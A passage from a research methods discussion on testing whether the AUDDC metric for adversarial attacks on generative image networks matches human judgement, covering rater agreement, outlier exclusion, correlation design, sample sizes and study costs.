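The last column is the product of the other two, which is reasonable because the sender and the receiver are different people. An attacker would choose the medium strength, so this pair's vulnerability, as judged by people, is 30%. If the AUDDC matches human judgement, pairs with a high AUDDC should have low vulnerability.

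Before comparing the ratings with any metric, the researchers should check how well the raters agree with one another. A simple way is to split the raters randomly into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. If the halves barely agree, noise in the ratings could explain a low correlation with the AUDDC. At least ten ratings per image would be sensible, because an average of only two can be noisy.

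Careless raters are hard to remove reliably. A standard method for video quality tests drops the rater whose answers correlate least with the average, and repeats this until every remaining correlation is at least 0.75. Saupe (2025), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, added raters who answered at random and found that this method's results changed the least of all the methods compared, but their error relative to the true quality was about twice that of the others. Dropping raters for disagreeing is also a problem when attacks half succeed, because honest raters will disagree about whether a smeared face shows the target, and that disagreement is part of what the study should measure. Checks with known answers, like those in SCOOTER, avoid this problem if the researchers fix the exclusion rule in advance.

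The researchers should then calculate correlations both within and between networks. The correlation within a network shows whether the AUDDC identifies the image pairs on which that network is most vulnerable. The correlation between networks uses each network's average and shows whether the AUDDC ranks the networks correctly. One can be high while the other is near zero, and combining all pairs from all networks into one correlation would hide the difference. Suppose three networks have average AUDDCs of 20, 40 and 60, and people find the first the easiest to attack and the third the hardest. The AUDDC then ranks the networks perfectly, even if its scores for individual pairs are unrelated to what people see. That ranking is enough for choosing a network, but not for studying which images are at risk.

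Both correlations need more data than the 2018 study provides. With 20 image pairs, a correlation of 0.3 within a network has a 95% interval from about −0.16 to 0.66, so it is compatible with both no agreement and fairly good agreement. A study needs about 85 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. For the correlation between networks, the sample size is the number of networks. To be significant at the 5% level, that correlation would have to exceed 0.95 with the four networks that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues inspected, or 0.58 with the 12 that they trained on each dataset.

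Such a study is affordable. Twelve networks, 85 image pairs and six strengths make 6,120 attacks for one dataset. Collecting ten answers to each of the two questions for every attack gives 122,400 ratings. If each rater judges 50 attacked images mixed with 50 others, that takes about 2,450 people. At SCOOTER's cost of roughly £215 for 50 raters, the total is about £10,500. If the researchers publish the ratings with the images, anyone could use them to test L2, SSIM, LPIPS and any later metric at no extra cost.
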